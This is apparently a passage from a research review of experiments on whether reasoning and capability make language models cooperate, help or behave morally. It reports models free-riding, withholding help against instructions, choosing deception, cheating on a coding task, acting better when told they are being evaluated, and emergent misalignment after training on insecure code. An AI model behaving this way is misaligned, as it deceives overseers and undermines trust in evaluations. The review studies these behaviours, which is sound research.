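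GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When Li and Shirado made it reason in five or six steps first, its contributions fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it contributed a third of the time. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and decide again had a similar effect. In one trial, its reasoning ended with a step about ensuring self-interest, which it had not been told to consider.

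They then compared four pairs of models, each with one model that reasons explicitly and one that does not. They ran every game 100 times.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Share given away in dictator game | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
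| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

All twelve figures fell. But only the Claude comparison uses the same model with its reasoning switched off and on, and there cooperation hardly changed, though Claude gave away less in the dictator game. The other pairs compare related but different models. Teaching o1 to reason took a great deal of extra training, which could have changed what it tends to aim for as well as how well it thinks. Extra training can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4o became less generous without any.

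Li and Shirado also ran three punishment games, in which a player can give up points to penalise someone who has behaved badly. In 98% of trials, GPT-4o gave up points to punish a player who had taken points from somebody else, and o1 did so in 59%. DeepSeek's and Anthropic's models showed no consistent pattern across these games.

Finally, GPT-4o and o1 played ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four. All-GPT-4o groups kept cooperating and earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups cooperated about a fifth of the time and earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. As the rounds went on, GPT-4o contributed less and o1 contributed somewhat more. Even so, cooperation in groups with two of each ended below 50%.

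These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence improves the conduct of any mind, and they also fit poorly with the idea that clever agents cooperate because they benefit from it. In the experiments by Proto and colleagues, the more intelligent students learned to cooperate in a repeated game, whereas the o1 groups never did, although they would have earned about five times as much. The comparison is a little unfair to o1, because the students knew that each round had a 75% chance of leading to another, while the models had only been told that future interactions were uncertain. The models also played in groups of four, where free-riders are harder to punish because a player who stops contributing hurts everybody.

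Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found something similar in a public goods game where players could join a group that allowed rewards and punishments. Out of 20 tokens, o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average, compared with 13.7 for GPT-4o and 18.7 for Llama 3.3. But contributions rose when a single model reasoned harder. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Even at high effort, nearly 30% of players were free-riders. The high-effort players also earned less per round than they would have if nobody had contributed, probably because they spent so much on punishing each other.

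### Whether newer models behave the same way

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and o1 that December, so both are old by late-2026 standards. The closest follow-up, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested six models in four games, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In single rounds, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. Gemini 3 Flash did so whether or not it could reason first.

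Tewolde and colleagues instructed each model to maximise its own points, which Li and Shirado did not, so a model that defected was following its instructions. This makes the result weaker evidence against the optimistic view than it appears. GPT-4o's cooperation isn't clearly a sign of kindness either. In some cases it recognised that defecting would earn more, but chose at random to stay unpredictable. Confused human players can seem generous for much the same reason.

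The same instruction makes *CoopEval* a good test of whether self-interest is enough for cooperation. On a scale where 0% is what the models would earn if everyone defected and 100% is what they would earn if everyone cooperated, their average earnings rose from 7% to 59% when they played repeatedly with the same partner. Earnings reached 80% when the models could agree on binding payments to each other, but only 23 to 32% when they changed partners every round, even though they could see how each new partner had behaved before. So capable models with entirely selfish instructions cooperate when cooperating earns them more, though less reliably than the theory allows.

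*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found another condition under which selfish reasoning leads to cooperation. Modern models defected in a single prisoner's dilemma, but switched to full cooperation when told that their similarity to the other player was above a threshold, which fell somewhere between 60 and 80%. Similarity matters because a similar player will probably make the same choice. In *CoopEval*, mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points, mutual defection earns each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the partner gets nothing. If the other player matches your choice with probability p, cooperating earns 2p on average and defecting earns p + 3(1 − p), so cooperating is better once p is above 75%. This reasoning doesn't require caring about the other player. It would also help copies of an AI cooperate with each other, but not with humans.

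Affonso's data may contain the cleanest repetition of Li and Shirado's comparison, because Affonso did not tell the models to be selfish. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39 to 40% of the time whether extended reasoning was on or off. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it. The large drop in cooperation that Li and Shirado found in GPT-4o therefore doesn't seem to be a general effect of reasoning, at least in games that last several rounds.

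Some models hardly respond to incentives. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared people with freely downloadable models in a repeated game. People cooperated much more when they kept the same partner than when their partners kept changing. Most of the models cooperated often in both cases, or cooperated more when partners changed. An agent that cooperated only for its own benefit would cooperate more with a fixed partner, so these models probably learned cooperation as a habit.

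### Capability and willingness to help

Games set a player's interests against the group's. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed that conflict. Ten copies of a model each held pieces of information that the others needed to complete tasks. Sending a piece carried no penalty, the sender kept a copy, and the instructions were to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

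Across eight models, capability had a correlation of only 0.16 with how well groups of each model did. With so few models, the true correlation could be anything from about −0.6 to 0.8. The individual cases are more informative. Groups of o3 completed 17% of the tasks that perfect play would have, while groups of the weaker o3-mini completed 50%.

Yadav and colleagues then tested whether the models did badly because they withheld help or because they couldn't do the task. When a program answered every request automatically, both o3 and o3-mini did more than 90% as well as perfect play, so they understood the task. When a program made all the requests and the models only had to answer them, o3 reached 15% of perfect play, o3-mini 17% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99%. Since o3 and o3-mini were about equally unhelpful, the large difference between them in the ordinary version must have come partly from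 something else. A small bonus for sharing made the unhelpful models share more, which suggests that they were treating their own score as the goal despite their instructions.

The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 fits the prediction that equally capable systems can behave very differently. It is also evidence against the idea that a clever system will at least be kind when that requires no sacrifice.

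An older result that seems to show kindness falling as ability rises is weak evidence of such a decline. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, asked five models how willing they would be to volunteer, donate, recycle and so on. GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than GPT-4o or DeepSeek V3, gave the most prosocial answers and scored higher than a group of 54 people. But the models only rated their intentions on a seven-point scale, while playing characters with specified ages, incomes and levels of empathy, so at best the answers show what GPT-3.5 predicted such people would say about themselves. The results also don't show a steady decline with ability, because Llama 3, a small model, gave the least prosocial answers of the five.

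*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examined what kind of failure becomes more common as models improve. It divided models' errors into a consistent part, in which a model keeps making the same mistake, and an inconsistent part, in which it does something different each time. The inconsistent share grew as models reasoned for longer. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions. They were also less consistent on the hardest ones, though this result was less clear.

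This is mildly reassuring about paperclip maximisers, which would pursue the wrong goal very consistently. But the inconsistent share of a model's error doesn't measure how badly it behaves. Suppose a small model makes 10 units of error, half of them inconsistent, and a large one makes 4 units, of which 3 are inconsistent. The inconsistent share has risen from 50% to 75%, although the large model makes fewer errors of both kinds. A model could also become less consistent and more harmful.

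Better reasoning doesn't automatically bring cognitive empathy, the skill of understanding others. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested how well models work out what other people believe, and found that reasoning models generally did no better than similar models that don't reason. Models such as o3 did worse when pushed to reason more. If general intelligence brought both cognitive empathy and concern for others, cognitive empathy should have been the easier one to acquire.

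### When reasoning makes models behave better

Two studies found that reasoning improved conduct, and they help to explain why other studies did not. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun et al., 2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty meant losing something. In one, a manager praises you for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. Models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time when they had to answer immediately. They favoured it more often when they reasoned first, and longer reasoning generally increased the rate further.

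Yuan and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes models more honest because honesty is their stable default and reasoning gives them more chances to return to it. When the researchers rephrased a question, sampled a new answer or added random noise inside the model, dishonest answers often flipped to honest ones, while honest answers mostly stayed the same. They doubt that the models were finding better arguments for honesty. If this account is right, a model whose training had made dishonesty the stable option might become more dishonest the longer it thought.

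Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) directly tested something close to this in *HarvestBench*. Their models drove tractors on a simulated farm to collect corn. When an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it without penalty or swerve, which usually used a little fuel. One version of the instructions said that the team's score would depend partly on whether it acted morally, without saying what that meant, and the other didn't mention morality. Brazilek and colleagues also switched reasoning on and off for two of the models.

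| Model | Instructions mention morality | Animals run over without reasoning | Animals run over with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | yes | 94.3% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no | 100.0% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | yes | 60.9% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | no | 98.3% | 91.0% |

Reasoning led the models to save most of the animals when the instructions gave them a reason to care about acting morally, but very few when the instructions did not. Model A predicts this result if the instruction is treated as the care weight. If reasoning improved the conduct of any mind, it should also have saved many animals when the instructions didn't mention morality. This is the best evidence from AI systems so far that intelligence serves aims that come from elsewhere, although it is limited to two AI models in one game.

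The models could also take corn from a neighbour's field, however, and they did so about as often whether or not the instructions mentioned morality. The game paused for a decision about each animal but never about the theft. A moral aim may do little when nothing prompts the system to apply it, much as a sympathetic driver may not think of the child he could injure.

The models' ranking again did not follow their capability. Given the same moral instructions, GPT-5.6 Terra ran over 0.4% of the animals in its way, Claude Sonnet 5 18%, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash 39%. The two models that could not reason ran over the most, 89% and 99%.

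### How bad behaviour spreads

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far beyond that task. They gave a model a little extra training on examples of computer code with security holes. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, models trained on narrow misbehaviour like this can start giving harmful advice and deceiving people about matters unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

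A leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character while learning to predict human writing, and later training selects one for it to play. If the later training examples show someone secretly writing dangerous code, the simplest way for the model to fit them may be to play a malicious character, who would also lie and give bad advice.

Several studies have looked for such characters inside models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a pattern of internal activity it calls a "toxic persona". Strengthening patterns of this type made a model behave worse, and weakening them made it behave better. A little training on harmless examples could also reverse the bad behavior, even when the examples were unrelated to ethics. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the structure responsible exists before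 anyone trains the model to misbehave.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced these patterns to their source. In four models, harmful training had strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Strengthening single features in well-behaved models made up to 62% of their answers misaligned. Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents of the kind that models learn from. The documents that activated the features most were often stories about villains, domination and people with harmful powers.

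*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues for a less dramatic explanation, that the bad behaviour spreads to similar cases just as anything else a model learns does. In all twelve of its tests, the less a question resembled the harmful training examples, the less the training affected the answer. The paper measured resemblance using the model's internal activity before that training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the effect was broad but uneven, and that the model's state before the training partly predicted where it would appear.

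The two explanations could both be right, since some questions may bring out a villainous persona more than others, but they have different implications for character. If training selects a whole persona, a model's honesty in ordinary conversation is some evidence of how it would act with much more power. If behaviour only spreads to similar cases, that honesty is weaker evidence, because having much more power is very unlike ordinary conversation.

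### Whether good behaviour spreads too

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether good conduct generalises in the same way. They trained two models with the same amount of computing power, but for one they replaced 5% of the usual training with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and fairness. This model did better on 44 of 53 tests that the new conversations had not been designed around, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It did statistically significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on 3.

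In a stricter version, all the new conversations were about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. In one of these, the model could get credit for a programming task only by cheating, and its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40%. So good traits do spread, but nobody should trust a model with much power if it still does badly on most such tasks.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, found a similar effect in a small model. Training it to refuse requests in a single category, either harassment or illegal acts, made it safer in other areas too. The researchers also wrote the examples to reflect different ethical theories. Models trained on examples that reflected consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, came to agree more with consequentialist statements than with statements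 about absolute duties. This fits the idea that training selects a whole outlook as well as a set of refusals.

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) notes that training a model in a good value can have bad side effects if the model associates that value with harmful behaviour. Human writing contains plenty of these associations, for example in descriptions of loyal henchmen and murderers with a strong sense of justice.

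Good behaviour in models is still far from a single quality. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI's models on many tests of good conduct, the average correlation between two tests was only about 0.11, lower than the 0.23 that the 1929 study found between different kinds of generosity in schoolchildren. A model that scores well on honesty may therefore do badly on another test.

These experiments resemble studies of twins with equal ability and different upbringings. Conduct changed a good deal even though computing power stayed the same. We would expect this if developers' training is a common cause that links capability and conduct, or if intelligence serves aims that training provides. Because the experiments held ability roughly constant, they could not detect any additional effect of intelligence.

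### Traits copied from human writing

Language models are a poor independent check on the human pattern because they learn from human writing, which contains real information about what traits go together. If clever people commit fewer crimes, biographies and newspapers will reflect that, and a model may learn to write clever characters as law-abiding.

The writing that models learn from also contains people's beliefs, which may be wrong. Models presumably learn the expectation that Myers and Everett found, that a more intelligent agent will be more moral. Suppose a developer trains a model to act as a brilliant assistant, and it becomes kinder. The kindness might come from the model's own ability, from the real tendencies of clever people, or from a popular belief about them. Finding the human pattern in such a model would add little to the human evidence, because the model may have copied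 the pattern from human writing. Models could also learn to associate intelligence with bad behavior, since fiction contains many criminal masterminds.

A model can pick up these patterns without the drives that produce them in humans. It may act decently because the character it is playing would, without needing anything like a social drive to keep playing that character. This could explain why small interventions change models so much. Few people would become generally malicious after a short course in writing bad code, or stop being malicious after a few harmless exercises.

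In a more ordinary example from *HarvestBench*, the moral instructions came with four short points about how the tractor worked, none of which mentioned animals. With these points, Sonnet 5 ran over 18% of the animals and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran over 39%. When Brazilek and colleagues removed the points, the rates fell to about 3% and 4%. They think the points made the models respond as operators following a machine's rules instead of as moral agents.

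Traits inherited from human writing still give optimists some reason for hope. If good conduct needs something like human motives, learning from that writing may be an easy way to give an AI system a rough copy of them. The copy is easier to damage than the original, and Byrnes fears that further training to achieve goals may wear it away. None of these experiments tests for the result that would surprise him most, kindness in a capable system that never learned from humans.

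### What good behaviour in a test can hide

As far as anyone knows, points in a game are worth nothing to a language model, so a model that gives away 50 of them may not have given up anything. Its choice could reflect its prediction of what a decent player would do without showing how it would act if it had something to lose.

The models Affonso tested usually had advance notice that the game would last ten rounds, so a player could defect in the tenth without risking retaliation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time in every round up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost 100% of the time in the first round and 57% of the time in the last, well above the 10 to 20% typical of people.

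Gemini 3 Pro behaved much as self-interest predicts, though this didn't show in the first nine rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 behaved more like an agent that values cooperation for its own sake. But Affonso points out that Claude may not have worked out, or been inclined to work out, that the last round was different. A partner would welcome cooperation for either reason, but only an agent that valued it for its own sake could be expected to keep cooperating after thinking harder.

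Reading a model's reasoning doesn't settle the matter. Yuan and colleagues cut off the written reasoning just before it revealed the decision and had another model guess the decision. The guesses were right about 97% of the time when the decision was honest, but only about 53% of the time when it was dishonest, which is close to chance. Much of the reasoning read like a balanced list of pros and cons, and then the model chose to deceive. In *HarvestBench*, models that spared animals often wrote that a moral agent would do so. Morality was part of their score, so a model could have written this whether it cared about the animals or the score.

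Models may also behave differently when they know someone is testing them. When Brazilek and colleagues told Sonnet 5 that the farm was an evaluation and that they were recording its actions, the share of animals it ran over fell from 19% to 10%. Haiku 4.5 showed no clear change. When told that their treatment of animals would be scored, both models ran over fewer than 1%. A more capable model might work out what a test was measuring without being told, and its good results would then be weaker evidence of how it behaves when nobody is checking.
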